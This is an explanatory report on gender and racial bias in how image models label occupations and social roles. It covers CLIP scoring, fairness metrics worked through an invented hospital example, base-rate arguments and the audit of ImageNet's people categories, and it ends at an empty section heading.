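# Bias in how image models label occupations and social roles

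## How image models assign occupations and social roles

Image models take in a picture and return words about it. Some of the words name things, such as a stethoscope or a corridor, and others name a person's occupation or social role, such as nurse, chef, teacher or bridegroom. Researchers who study bias in these labels examine whether they change with the gender, race or age of the person shown while the rest of the picture stays the same, and whether a model links an occupation to one group without evidence in the picture. Much of the difficulty arises because a person's occupation is often only partly visible in a picture, or not visible at all.

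A photograph of a person in scrubs in a hospital corridor supports the labels "person", "scrubs" and probably "hospital". The person probably works there, but the picture does not show whether they are a nurse, a surgeon, a student on placement or a physician assistant (a clinician who works under a doctor's supervision). *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) gives this scene as an example of a picture that could realistically show either a doctor or a nurse. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), a set of 32,000 annotated photographs for testing vision models, allowed annotators to give such a person a second label. Many models still return only one label, and how they produce it depends on how they are built.

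### Three kinds of model

The oldest design is a classifier with a fixed list of labels. An encoder turns the picture into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a final layer holds one set of weights for each label. The model learns these weights from hand-labelled photographs, often with categories from ImageNet, a photo collection organised by the WordNet dictionary. If the list contains "nurse" but not "physician assistant", the model can never label someone a physician assistant. Adding that label requires collecting new labelled pictures and training again.

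*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) removed that restriction with CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from 400 million pictures and the texts that accompanied them on the internet. CLIP has one encoder that turns pictures into vectors and another that does the same for text. Training on large batches of pairs adjusts both encoders until each picture's vector lies close to the vector of its own text and far from those of the other texts. Whatever the model learns about the word "nurse" comes from the photographs that people happened to put next to it. After training, a user can write any list of labels and have the model pick the one whose text best matches a picture, which is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training on that list.

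The third kind of model answers questions in words. The four models that Fraser and Kiritchenko tested each joined a picture encoder, such as CLIP's, to a large language model through a connecting module. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a later model with the same design. The model starts from the encoder of SigLIP 2, a newer relative of CLIP. It condenses each two-by-two block of picture features into one "visual token" and passes the tokens to a language model, which writes the answer. Researchers use "vision-language model" for both this kind and the CLIP type.

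A question-answering model is given a list of labels only if the question supplies one, so the wording of the question matters a great deal. "Describe this picture" allows the answer "a person in scrubs", while "Is this person a doctor or a nurse? Choose only one" forces a choice between two occupations. A model can still abstain by answering that the picture doesn't provide enough information, but the models in Fraser and Kiritchenko's experiments generally did so less than 20% of the time. Newer models are more careful when the question is open. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) showed Qwen2.5-VL 60 pictures of nurses whose gender was not visible. When asked what the person was doing, the model never mentioned a gender. When told to guess male or female in one word, it answered "female" for 65% of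 the pictures and "male" for the rest.

### From picture to label, step by step

Models of the CLIP type use simple arithmetic, and many of the question-answering models contain their encoders. The picture encoder turns the corridor photograph into a vector *v*. The text encoder turns each candidate label into a vector too, usually after the label is placed in a short sentence such as "a photo of a nurse" or "a photo of a doctor". Radford and colleagues recommend the sentence because captions on the internet are rarely a single word, and because a bare word can be ambiguous ("boxer" is a breed of dog as well as an athlete).

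Next comes the cosine similarity between *v* and each text vector, which measures how nearly the two point in the same direction. The model multiplies each cosine by a fixed scale γ, and a function called the softmax turns the results into shares that add up to one. For *K* labels with text vectors *t*₁ to *t*ₖ, the share of label *k* is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\gamma \cos(v, t_k))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(\gamma \cos(v, t_j))}$$

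Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, give γ as 100 for the two CLIP models they examined. At that value, a lead of 0.01 in cosine similarity multiplies the odds between two labels by about 2.7, and a lead of 0.04 multiplies them by about 55, so a high percentage for one label can come from a very small difference in similarity.

The table works through the corridor picture. The cosines are invented for the example; the scale is CLIP's.

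| Label | Cosine | Share with three labels | Share with four labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.262 | 54% | 27% |
| doctor | 0.258 | 36% | 18% |
| surgeon | 0.245 | 10% | 5% |
| physician assistant | 0.268 | not offered | 50% |

The percentages are shares among the labels provided, so they depend on which labels are listed. Adding "physician assistant" to the three labels changes the answer from "nurse" to "physician assistant" and halves the share for "nurse", even though the picture and its cosine similarity to "nurse" stay the same. The odds between "nurse" and "doctor" remain about three to two, because an added label reduces every other label's share by the same proportion. The shares for these four labels would add up to 100% even for a photograph of an empty corridor.

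In *Leveraging Diffusion Perturbations for Measuring Fairness in Computer Vision*, Lui, Chia and colleagues (2023) generated pictures of five occupations and used CLIP to label them. CLIP was 95.2% accurate when choosing from an easy list of ten labels, in which the closest alternative to "doctor" was "nurse". Its accuracy fell to 68.6% with harder lists of eight closely related jobs. The most common wrong label for doctors was "physician assistant". This label counted as wrong only because the image generator had been prompted for a doctor, and it is hard to see how a human judge could have told the two jobs apart from the picture.

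Leaving out a label can make a model's classifications more harmful. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on photographs of faces, using labels for race and gender along with words such as "criminal" and "animal". CLIP put 35.0% of the pictures of children aged three to nine in a crime-related or non-human category. When the researchers added the label "child", this fell to 4.3%. They use the term "class design" for the choice of labels, which is made by whoever writes the list.

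The cut-off for keeping a label also affects which occupations appear. Radford and colleagues tested a model on photographs of members of the US Congress, using a list of 300 occupations. When they kept only labels with a probability above 4%, "lawmaker" and "legislator" were among the top labels for both men and women. At a cut-off of 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for the women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for the men.

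SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, is a CLIP-type model trained without a softmax. It treats each pairing of a picture with a text as a separate yes-or-no question, so the score for "nurse" does not depend on which other labels are present, though a new label can still score higher. *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that users of SigLIP typically apply a softmax over the candidate labels when they classify. This makes each score depend on the other labels again. Sahoo and colleagues chose not to apply a softmax because the model had not been trained with one.

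### What the label may rest on

A cosine is one number for a whole picture, so it doesn't show which part of the picture produced it. Clothing is an obvious cue, though a weak one in the hospital corridor because so many staff wear scrubs. A chef's jacket is more specific. Tools can help where clothing does not. Lui and colleagues had to include a white coat and a stethoscope in their prompt to get recognisable doctors. The setting, such as a cockpit or a flower shop, and the activity, such as cutting hair or arranging a bouquet, may also be cues.

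Image models can also use a person's body and face, including hair, skin, build and apparent age, to assign an occupation. These features correlate with occupation in the labour force and in published photographs, although they are not part of doing the job and do not establish what the individual pictured does for a living. Training that rewards correct matches will reward the use of any feature that helps.

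Legitimate cues to a person's occupation are hard to separate cleanly from doubtful ones. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CLIP the Bias* that a model could link pilots with men even if its training data showed equal numbers of male and female pilots, because cockpits resemble machines and machines may appear with men elsewhere in the data. Clothing can indicate gender as well as occupation. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues changed the colour of the clothes in their pictures from blue to pink, the male signal inside the model dropped substantially. Backgrounds can also affect a model's scores, even in pictures without people. Sahoo and colleagues found that changing the background behind a bird changed the gap between the two best-scoring labels, which is often used as a measure of confidence. A kitchen background might similarly affect how confidently a model labels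 a nurse.

### Why a role is harder than an object

A dog is always a dog and generally looks like one, but people take up roles and leave them. A role usually depends on a contract, a qualification, a ceremony or a relationship to someone outside the image, so a person's clothes may not show it. A chef is still a chef after going home and changing, and a guest at a costume party can wear a white jacket and tall hat without being one.

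A photograph of someone in scrubs doesn't show whether they are a registered nurse. In the United Kingdom, that depends on whether their name is on a register, and the regulator, the NMC, warns that it is an offence to pose as a registered nurse with intent to deceive. The word "nurse" on its own is even less settled, because the government is still asking for evidence on which professions and roles should be allowed to use it, according to the RCN's *Campaign to protect the title 'nurse' moves closer to becoming law*.

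People also have trouble telling occupations apart in person, where they have more information than a model gets from one still picture. A 2025 review of physician assistants in England recommended national clothing, lanyards and badges to distinguish them from doctors, according to NHS Employers. A patient's relative told BBC News, in *Physician associates need new job title, says review*, that families under stress do not register who is who even when staff introduce themselves.

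*Visual Social Relationship Recognition* (2018) used a varied collection of 23,311 pictures of people, and somebody had a recognisable occupation in 10,034 of them, or 43%. This is a rough indication of how often occupations are visible, and the share would differ in another collection, but a system that must assign an occupation to every person will often be guessing.

The same caution applies to the groups that bias tests compare. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) argues that race, gender and disability are social constructs whose meaning shifts with context, and that computer vision tends to treat them as fixed categories that can be identified from an image. Most researchers in this field therefore use the term "perceived gender presentation" for the gender that annotators infer from a person's appearance. *VISOGENDER* (Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023), whose annotators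 relied on facial features, hair, clothing and similar signals, acknowledges that its labels may differ from the identity of the person shown.

### Two directions of testing

Bias tests either vary the person and ask about the occupation, or make the occupation clear and ask about gender. Fraser and Kiritchenko, for instance, generated sets of nearly identical pictures in which only the subject's gender and skin colour differed, and asked whether the person was a doctor or a nurse. Marin-Llobet and colleagues used the second kind of test with faceless figures at work. Hall and colleagues used it with visible people, checking whether a model matches a given photograph with "the doctor and her stethoscope" or "the doctor and his stethoscope".

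A model's tendency to infer occupation from gender does not reveal how it infers gender from occupation. In the United States, 87.3% of nurses are women, according to the labour statistics that Marin-Llobet and colleagues use, yet only a small share of women are nurses. Models show a similar mismatch. Fraser and Kiritchenko found that an early version of LLaVA leaned towards the female-dominated job when the picture showed a woman. Marin-Llobet and colleagues found that a later version guessed "male" for 58% of nurses whose gender was hidden. An auditor who ran only the second test might conclude that the model did not associate nursing with women.

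When the true occupation is known, the usual measure is recall, the share of people in an occupation whom the model labels correctly. Suppose a set contains 100 women and 100 men who are nurses, and the model labels 90 of the women and 70 of the men as nurses. Recall is 90% for women and 70% for men, a gap of 20 percentage points. This apparent advantage for women may come from a tendency to label any woman in scrubs as a nurse. That tendency would also lower recall for women who are doctors, so recall for one occupation means little without recall for similar occupations.

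Association bias is a model's tendency to link an occupation to a group when the picture gives no evidence for the link. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measure it by comparing the average probability a model assigns to an occupation across pictures of different groups. If "nurse" averages 0.30 for pictures of women and 0.12 for pictures of men, the difference is 0.18. Their measure is the largest such difference across all groups and occupations. It isolates association bias only if the sets of pictures are otherwise alike, because an accurate model will also show a difference if more of the women are pictured in hospitals.

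A model's tendency to link particular occupations with particular groups is distinct from representation bias, which is a lean towards one group overall, whatever the occupation. Reducing one does not necessarily reduce the other. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that its model has much lower representation bias than its predecessor, 7.3 against 35.5 for one model size, after training on data that the developers had adjusted for bias. That figure does not measure how strongly the model associates nursing with women.

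### Where the labels go

Photo search uses the same scoring as CLIP-type labeling, but it scores many pictures against one text query instead of many labels against one picture. A search for "doctor" that returns mostly men does representational harm, which is harm through how a group is depicted, even if every picture does show a doctor. A single wrong word matters more in image descriptions for blind users, because a listener who hears "nurse" cannot look at the picture and see that it shows only a woman in scrubs.

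The least visible use of image models is in building other models. Developers often clean their training data by discarding pictures that match their captions poorly. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues describe one such filter, which drops image-caption pairs with low similarity scores. If the scoring model gives "a nurse at work" a lower match for a man than for a woman, the filter will discard a larger share of the pictures of male nurses, and the next model will have fewer of them to learn from.

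## What would make an occupation label correct or fair

An employer or a professional register could confirm whether the person in scrubs is a nurse, but it is less clear whether a model should have answered "nurse" from the picture alone. Researchers judge such answers by several standards, which can conflict, as the example of an invented hospital shows.

### One thousand people in scrubs

Suppose a collection holds pictures of 1,000 people in scrubs, 800 of them nurses and 200 doctors. Women make up 87% of the nurses and 40% of the doctors, so there are 696 female and 104 male nurses, and 80 female and 120 male doctors. Nothing in the pictures except a person's gender helps to tell the nurses from the doctors.

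Overall accuracy is the share of people a model labels correctly. A model that labels everyone a nurse gets 800 right. A model that labels every woman a nurse and every man a doctor gets 816, so training that rewards correct answers would favour this gender rule.

The whole gain comes from the men. Both rules label all 776 women nurses, and both are therefore wrong about the 80 women who are doctors. Moving from the all-nurse rule to the gender rule corrects the labels of 120 men who are doctors and spoils those of 104 men who are nurses, for a net gain of 16 people. Recall makes this visible:

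| Group | Recall, all-nurse rule | Recall, gender rule |
|---|---|---|
| Women who are nurses (696) | 100% | 100% |
| Men who are nurses (104) | 100% | 0% |
| Women who are doctors (80) | 0% | 0% |
| Men who are doctors (120) | 0% | 100% |

Equal recall means that a model recognises women and men in the same occupation equally often. FACET reports a recall gap, which measures how far a model falls short of this standard. The gender rule has a gap of 100 percentage points in both occupations. The all-nurse rule has no gap, but only because it never recognises a doctor of either gender.

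The gender rule also exaggerates the real gender difference between the two occupations. Women are 87% of actual nurses and 40% of actual doctors, but they are 100% of the people the rule labels nurses and 0% of those it labels doctors. If the training data had the real proportions, this would be an extreme case of bias amplification, which researchers have also measured in trained models.

### The same answer, or no answer

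Under another standard, a model should give the same answer for matched images, which differ only in the person's gender, race or age. The gender rule fails this test on every pair of a man and a woman. Auditors can apply the test without knowing anyone's true occupation, which is useful for artificial images, where the people have none.

Fraser and Kiritchenko, whose PAIRS pictures are ambiguous, accept a model that either abstains or gives the same distribution of answers for every group. A cue such as an expensive suit may make the model more likely to answer with a high-status job, but the effect has to be equally large for a Black woman and a white man.

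The all-nurse rule passes this test, and so would a rule that labelled everyone a doctor and got 800 of the 1,000 wrong. The test only detects whether gender influences the answer, so a useless model can pass it.

Abstaining on all 1,000 pictures produces no wrong labels, and "a healthcare worker in scrubs" still gives a blind user most of what the picture shows. Whether abstaining is better than guessing depends on how bad a mistake is. If a right label earns one point and a wrong one loses *c* points, the gender rule scores 816 − 184*c* and abstaining scores zero, so abstaining is better when *c* is more than about 4.4.

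Abstention can also be biased. Suppose a developer lets the model answer only when its confidence is at least 80%, and the model uses gender. A woman in scrubs has a 90% chance of being a nurse (696 out of 776), while a man has only a 54% chance of being a doctor (120 out of 224). The model would label every woman a nurse and abstain on every man. It would seem cautious and be right about 90% of the people it labelled, but it would mislabel every woman doctor. An auditor therefore also has to compare abstention rates between groups. Fraser and Kiritchenko did so and found that their models abstained at similar rates for men and women.

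### Matching the workforce, or equal shares

Many audits compare the gender mix of a model's labels with the labour-force baseline. In the example, the two match if women are 87% of the people labelled nurses and 40% of those labelled doctors. Randomly labelling 90% of the women and 46% of the men as nurses, and everyone else as doctors, would achieve this on average, but only about 745 labels would be right, fewer than under the all-nurse rule.

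A good model's labels can also differ from the labour statistics. In this example, the pictures also include a name badge, and a model that ignores gender reads it correctly for 90% of the people in every group. The table compares this badge reader with the other rules.

| Rule | Labels right | Recall for doctors, women / men | Same answer for matched images | Women among labelled nurses | Women among labelled doctors |
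|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-nurse | 800 | 0% / 0% | yes | 78% | nobody labelled |
| Gender | 816 | 0% / 100% | no | 100% | 0% |
| Lottery | 745 | 10% / 54% | no | 87% | 40% |
| Badge reader | 900 | 90% / 90% | yes | 86% | 54% |

The badge reader is the most accurate, has equal recall and treats matched images alike, yet 54% of the people it labels as doctors are women, when the true figure is 40%. It misreads a tenth of women nurses' badges, and there are so many women nurses that these errors add about 70 women to the "doctors", nearly as many as the 72 women doctors it correctly identifies. An auditor using only labour statistics might report a bias in favour of women doctors.

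The same imbalance makes the label less reliable for women. The badge reader's "doctor" label is right for 91% of the men who receive it but only 51% of the women. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) states that if groups differ in their base rates and prediction is imperfect, a model cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable labels across groups. Here, the base rate is the share of people in scrubs who are doctors, which is 10% for women and 54% for men. Better evidence reduces the conflict. If 99% of badges were read correctly, the "doctor" label would be right for 92% of the women who received it and 99% of the men.

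Equal shares can mean that half of the people under each label are women. No model can meet that standard and label everyone in this collection, because 776 of the 1,000 people are women. It would have to leave at least 552 women without a label. A photo search can meet the standard more easily, since it only has to choose which pictures to show first.

Equal shares can also mean that a model gives each label to the same proportion of women as of men, which researchers call statistical parity. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that parity conflicts with calibration when base rates differ. Scores are calibrated if, in each group, 70% of the people given a 70% chance of being a doctor are doctors. Calibrated scores for "doctor" would average 10% for the women in scrubs and 54% for the men, but parity requires the same average for both.

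An image model could aim for real gender proportions or equal ones. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) studied which of these people consider appropriate in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*. They asked 719 people in the United States to estimate the real gender mix of six categories, including nurses and chief executives. Each participant then looked at eleven AI-generated pictures for one category, each showing ten people, with the number of women ranging from zero to ten, and indicated which mix was appropriate.

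Participants' choices followed their estimates of the real numbers. About 26% of all answers matched the participant's estimate exactly, and only 5% favoured equal numbers where the participant believed the real numbers were unequal. A further 14% favoured a picture with nobody from the minority gender, apparently because these participants wanted a typical example. But the estimates were not always accurate. Participants thought that 24% of nurses were men, about twice the share in the American statistics, and on average they wanted somewhat more men than that in the pictures.

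The study's result concerns generated images and doesn't carry over easily to labelling. A request for "a nurse" doesn't specify a gender, so the developer of an image generator has to choose some mix. A photograph shows a particular person who has a particular job, and a model can't identify that job from the mix of nurses that users prefer. Richter and colleagues also caution that users' preferences don't determine what is ethically appropriate.

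### The case for using gender

A defender of the gender rule could say that it is simply sound statistics. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, set out the argument with a man and a woman who have each performed surgery. Nurses perform some surgery too, such as removing skin cancers, and more doctors are men. If surgery is equally strong evidence for both people, the man is more likely to be a doctor. Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference:

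$$\frac{P(\text{doctor} \mid \text{cue})}{P(\text{nurse} \mid \text{cue})} = \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{doctor})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{nurse})} \times \frac{P(\text{doctor})}{P(\text{nurse})}$$

The last fraction is the odds before anyone has seen the cue. For the men in scrubs, the odds are 120 to 104, or about 1.15, and for the women they are 80 to 696, or about 0.115. Gender alone changes the odds tenfold, so a model that ignores it leaves out information.

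People dislike this reasoning in others but use it themselves. In one experiment by Cao and colleagues, 93% of 199 participants answered that the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors. They gave someone who judged the man more likely an average of 2.3 out of 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. Other participants, asked to state probabilities, gave a man who had performed surgery an 86% chance of being the doctor and a woman who had done so a 78% chance. In a later experiment, participants judged a man more likely than a woman to be a pilot on identical evidence, and then criticised someone else for making the equivalent judgment about doctors.

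The formula also shows how the argument disadvantages a woman who is a doctor. Suppose the picture contains a cue that is five times as common among doctors as among nurses. The cue raises a man's chance of being a doctor to 85% but a woman's only to 36%, so a model that picks the more likely label still labels her a nurse. The model would label a man a doctor without any cue, but it would label her a doctor only if the cue were at least 8.7 times as common among doctors as among nurses.

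Cao and Banaji (2016), in *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment*, argue that base rates and even-handedness should both be set aside once the facts about an individual are known. After learning that Elizabeth was the doctor and Jonathan the nurse, their 574 participants reported this correctly but still associated "doctor" more closely with Jonathan on a timed test. A legible badge showing a person's occupation is such a fact, and a model that let gender outweigh it would be clearly wrong, whatever one thinks of base rates.

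The remaining pictures are those with no badge. Bolinger's *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* discusses a dinner that the historian John Hope Franklin hosted at the Cosmos Club, where a woman handed him her coat-check ticket and ordered him to fetch her coat. Nearly all the other Black men in the building were attendants, so her guess that he was one was probable. Bolinger does not object to her thinking it probable, but faults her for treating it as settled and no longer considering the alternative, when the evidence was too weak given the harm a mistake would do.

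When a model assigns a 90% probability to "nurse", the one-word label "nurse" omits the 10% it assigns to other possibilities. The label "possibly a nurse" would convey that uncertainty.

Bolinger also argues that mistakes of this sort repeatedly fall on the same people and add up. If the gender rule's 184 errors in 1,000 were scattered at random, a woman doctor who appeared in ten pictures would expect about two wrong labels. The gender rule actually gives her ten. This is a good reply to anyone who quotes only the overall accuracy. But it counts equally against the all-nurse rule, which also mislabels her every time, so it supports abstaining or finding better evidence.

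A more practical reply is that the base rate changes over time and differs between countries. According to the OECD's *Women make up most of the health sector workers* (2017), women made up an average of 29% of doctors across its member countries in 1990, 38% in 2000 and 46% in 2015. In more recent OECD figures, the average passed half for the first time in 2023, with over 70% in Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania and around 25% in Japan and Korea.

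If the 800 nurses stay the same and only the share of women among the doctors changes, the gender rule can do better or worse than the all-nurse rule. It labels 838 people correctly with the 1990 share of women, but only 756 with 70% women, which is fewer than the 800 the all-nurse rule gets right. Its advantage disappears once women are more than 48% of doctors, a level the OECD average passed between 2015 and 2023. These totals are only illustrations, because hospitals also differ in other ways, including how many men are nurses. But no single base rate is right for a model trained on pictures from many countries and decades, and the photograph being labeled may not come with a place or date.

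### What a wrong label does

People who study workplaces call the gender rule's error about women doctors "role incredulity." *When People Assume You're Not In Charge Because You're a Woman* defines it as the mistaken assumption that a woman holds a support or stereotypically female role, such as assistant or nurse, when she is the executive, professor or doctor. Women then spend time and energy proving their role, their words may carry less authority, and employers may be less likely to hire them for male-dominated jobs.

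The mistake is common in hospitals. In *Association of Perceived Role Misidentification With Use of Role Identity Badges*, which covered 161 resident physicians, 79% of the women and 24% of the men reported that others frequently mistook their role. Participants interviewed for *Gender-based discrimination shapes psychological safety and professional identity in clinical settings* described the reverse mistake, in which patients took men in nursing for doctors. Those men correspond to the 104 male nurses in the example, although being taken for a doctor probably harms them less.

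Goldstein, Klosterman and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of an Orthopaedic Surgeon's Attire on Patient Perceptions*, came close to giving people the matched-image test. They showed 238 clinic patients photographs of a man and a woman in similar clothes and asked for each person's role. When the two wore scrubs, 34% of patients thought the man was a surgeon and 21% thought the woman was, while 40% thought the man was a nurse and 50% thought the woman was. Adding a white coat raised the surgeon figures to 74% for the man and 57% for the woman, so a gap remained. The survey used only one man and one woman, and differences between those two individuals may account for part of the gap. The survey also cannot separate prejudice from the use of base rates, since women were only 4% of the members of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons in 2016.

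When an image model makes this mistake, usually nobody loses a job or a loan directly. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, examine what goes wrong instead in image tagging, the task of attaching words to a picture for people to read or search. They treat representational harm as damage to the standing of a whole social group, and they distinguish four types:

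- Reifying a group means treating its boundaries as natural and visible, as a system does when it sorts everyone into men and women by appearance.
- Stereotyping applies an over-general belief about a group, as when a system tags women who are doctors as nurses.
- Demeaning a group suggests that its members deserve less respect. Tagging a religious group's wedding clothes as a "costume" does this, which matters for a label like "bridegroom".
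- Erasing a group means failing to recognise its members or the things bound up with their identity, as when a system omits the tag "person" for people wearing hijabs.

The gender rule stereotypes directly. A search for "doctor" over its labels would return 224 men, nearly half of them nurses, and no women. Accurate tags can stereotype too. Katzman and colleagues point to systems that tend to give men tags about their profession and women tags about their looks. All of those tags might be true, and comparing recall within each occupation could miss the pattern.

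Katzman and colleagues also list the harm of denying people the ability to say for themselves which group they belong to. Bias tests that rely on perceived gender presentation have this problem too.

*Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tested how harmful such errors are, using mislabelled objects in photo search, such as an oven wrongly detected in a picture of a woman. In one study, 100 people rated how personally harmful various errors were, from 0 to 9. Women rated stereotype-reinforcing errors about one point higher than neutral ones, while men showed no clear difference. A separate experiment with 600 people found no measurable change in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour after participants saw a page of stereotyped errors. One page is little exposure, and the researchers think long-term observation would be a better way to study such effects.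 Mislabelling someone's occupation may also hurt more than mislabelling an object.

A developer would have difficulty using these ratings as a guide. In a further study with 300 people, men found it worse when a system wrongly attached an item such as lipstick to a man than to a woman. Wang and colleagues suggest that anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people may explain this. They argue that developers should give such reactions less weight, but that is a moral judgment that can't be derived from the ratings.

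Removing one harm can produce another. Katzman and colleagues note that deleting tags for social groups avoids presenting them as natural categories but may erase them. Forcing the tags for different groups into the same proportions can reduce stereotyping but may also hide how belonging to a group has shaped people's lives. They expect the right choice to depend on the use. A social media company might drop a risky tag, while developers of a tool for blind users might decide that leaving a group out is worse than sometimes getting a tag wrong.

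## Audits of label lists: the people categories in ImageNet

A developer can drop a risky tag only after someone has read the list of tags. ImageNet is the photo collection that supplied the categories for many fixed-list classifiers, but no one thoroughly reviewed its people categories until about ten years after its first release. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) reviewed all 2,832 in *Towards Fairer Datasets* and concluded that at most 158 should stay. Two of the five researchers, Jia Deng and Fei-Fei Li, had helped create ImageNet.

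The full ImageNet collection has about 14 million pictures in 21,841 categories. Most research uses a subset of 1,000 categories from an annual competition, and only three of those describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Categories describing people held about 8% of all the pictures in the full collection, but those outside the subset got little attention.

### How a noun became a set of pictures

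The categories come from WordNet, which psychologists and linguists at Princeton began compiling by hand in 1985. WordNet groups nouns into synsets, which are sets of synonyms for one concept, and arranges them by "is a" relations (a coffee table is a table). The ImageNet team set out to illustrate all of these nouns with photographs.

ImageNet took its people categories from WordNet, which includes words because they exist in English, whether or not anyone could recognise what they describe by sight. The list therefore contained "philanthropist", "policyholder" and "great-niece", as well as slurs. In 2009 the ImageNet team removed categories whose definitions carried a warning such as "offensive" or "derogatory", but many offensive categories had no warning and stayed in.

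To find pictures of philanthropists, the team then queried several search engines, expanding the search terms and translating them into other languages. Search engines at the time relied mostly on captions and tags, and only about 10% of the results were right. The results also over-represented whatever looked most distinctive. Yang and colleagues give the example of "Bahamian", a category made up mainly of people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Stock photographs add to the problem, because photographers stage them to be recognisable at a glance.

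Finally, more than 50,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, checked over 160 million candidate pictures. Each worker saw one concept with its definition and a link to Wikipedia, and clicked on every picture that contained it. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that the workers had no other labels to choose from. For example, a worker who saw a woman in scrubs under the heading "nurse" was not asked whether "surgeon" might fit better.

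People tend to answer yes to such questions, especially when the picture fits a stereotype. To guard against weak evidence, the ImageNet team required more workers to agree when a concept was hard to picture. But workers agree most readily on the most distinctive pictures, so this safeguard could remove ordinary ones. For example, an accurately captioned photo of a Bahamian in a T-shirt would probably have failed the check.

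The images in a category could differ considerably from its definition. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), annotators who re-examined the 1,000-category subset had to write new working definitions based on the pictures. The "tiger cat" category, for instance, contained striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

### From 2,832 categories to 1,239

In the first step of the audit, twelve graduate students from four countries read each synset's definition and, from the words alone, marked the synset as offensive, sensitive or safe. Offensive words included slurs and profanity. Sensitive words were those that could offend if misapplied, such as words for religion or sexual orientation, or words with bad connotations, such as "thief". The students were told to ignore whether a photograph could show what a word described.

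The students judged 1,593 categories unsafe. Yang and colleagues count 2,394 categories as either safe or sensitive, which implies that 438 of the unsafe ones were offensive and 1,155 sensitive. The procedure strongly favoured rejection, since every word was marked offensive by default and the students had instructions to reject a word if they were in any doubt. They rejected "orphan" and "taxi dancer", a person whom customers pay to dance with them. The remaining 1,239 categories contained 577,244 pictures.

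Only twelve students, all from one university department, judged which categories were offensive. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time, and they planned to let visitors to the ImageNet website report other offensive categories.

### Rating how easily a word calls up a picture

Many of the remaining words were harmless but unsuitable for a photo collection. To find them, the researchers used imageability, a measure from psycholinguistics of how easily a word brings a picture to mind. Psychologists usually have people rate words from 1 to 7 and average the answers. Yang and colleagues used a scale from 1 ("very hard") to 5 ("very easy") and recruited their raters on Mechanical Turk.

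Each rater saw the word, its synonyms and its definition. The instructions listed "police woman", "ballet dancer" and "swimmer" as very easy words and "liar", "perfectionist" and "atheist" as very hard ones. "Professor" was listed as in between, because professors share some features but can look very different.

To catch careless raters, the researchers mixed in 20 words whose ratings they had fixed in advance, ten at 5 and ten at 1. They computed each rater's error on these questions as

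$$\text{Error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q}(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2}$$

where *Q* is the set of check questions the rater answered, $\hat{x}_i$ is the rating given and $x_i$ the fixed one. They discarded all the ratings of anyone with an error of 2 or more. A person who clicked "3" every time would have an error of exactly 2 and drop out.

Each word got at least four ratings. The researchers stopped collecting ratings for a word once the latest three fell within one standard deviation of the average of the earlier ones, so words that raters disagreed on got more. The average was 8.8 ratings per word. A word could get a perfect 5.0 from only four people if they all gave it a 5.

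Raters closely agreed that "nurse" was clearly imageable. However, "nurse" was one of the check words for which the researchers had set an expected rating of 5. "Irreligionist", their example of agreement at the low end of the scale, was also a check word. Raters who strongly disagreed on these words were therefore more likely to be excluded, though one unusual answer wouldn't have been enough. The checks didn't fully determine the ratings, since "skier", which also had an expected rating of 5, averaged 4.50.

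The median score for the 1,239 words was 2.60. Only 158 scored 4 or more, the cut-off that Yang and colleagues chose after looking through the results. "Rock star" (4.86) and "cashier" (4.20) met the cut-off, but "bookworm" (3.77), "job candidate" (2.64) and "hobbyist" (1.20) did not. Some occupations also scored too low, including epidemiologist, demographer and piano maker. The 158 categories contained 133,697 pictures, about 11% of those in the original people categories.

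### Why "daughter" scored 5.0

Raters scored how easily each word calls up a picture, which is different from how easily a person could work out the word from a picture. "Daughter" got the highest possible score and "sister" got 4.6, although nothing in a photograph shows that a woman is someone's daughter. Yang and colleagues suggest that raters thought of their own daughters and sisters.

Imageability ratings measure how easily people can picture what a word describes, but an image model has to recognise the role in a photograph. Most people can picture a nurse, probably in scrubs, so a high rating for "nurse" is reasonable. Yet a person in scrubs in a hospital corridor could be a surgeon. A strong stereotype can raise a word's score because it gives everyone the same picture to think of. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that ease of recognition would be more relevant to computer vision,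 but they chose imageability because psychologists had well-tested ways to measure it. A more direct test would show people photographs and count how often they named the role correctly.

Low scores have a similar problem. "Cotter", a word for a Scottish Highland peasant, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36. Cotters are presumably no harder to picture than other peasants, but few raters would have known the word.

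A high score also doesn't mean that the pictures in a category are representative. The pictures for "mother", which scored 4.3, mainly show women holding children, and those for "beekeeper", which scored 4.6, mostly show people with bees. A search engine would rarely return a photograph of a mother without her children for "mother", and a worker would have no way to confirm that she is one.

### Whether imageable roles are easier for a model

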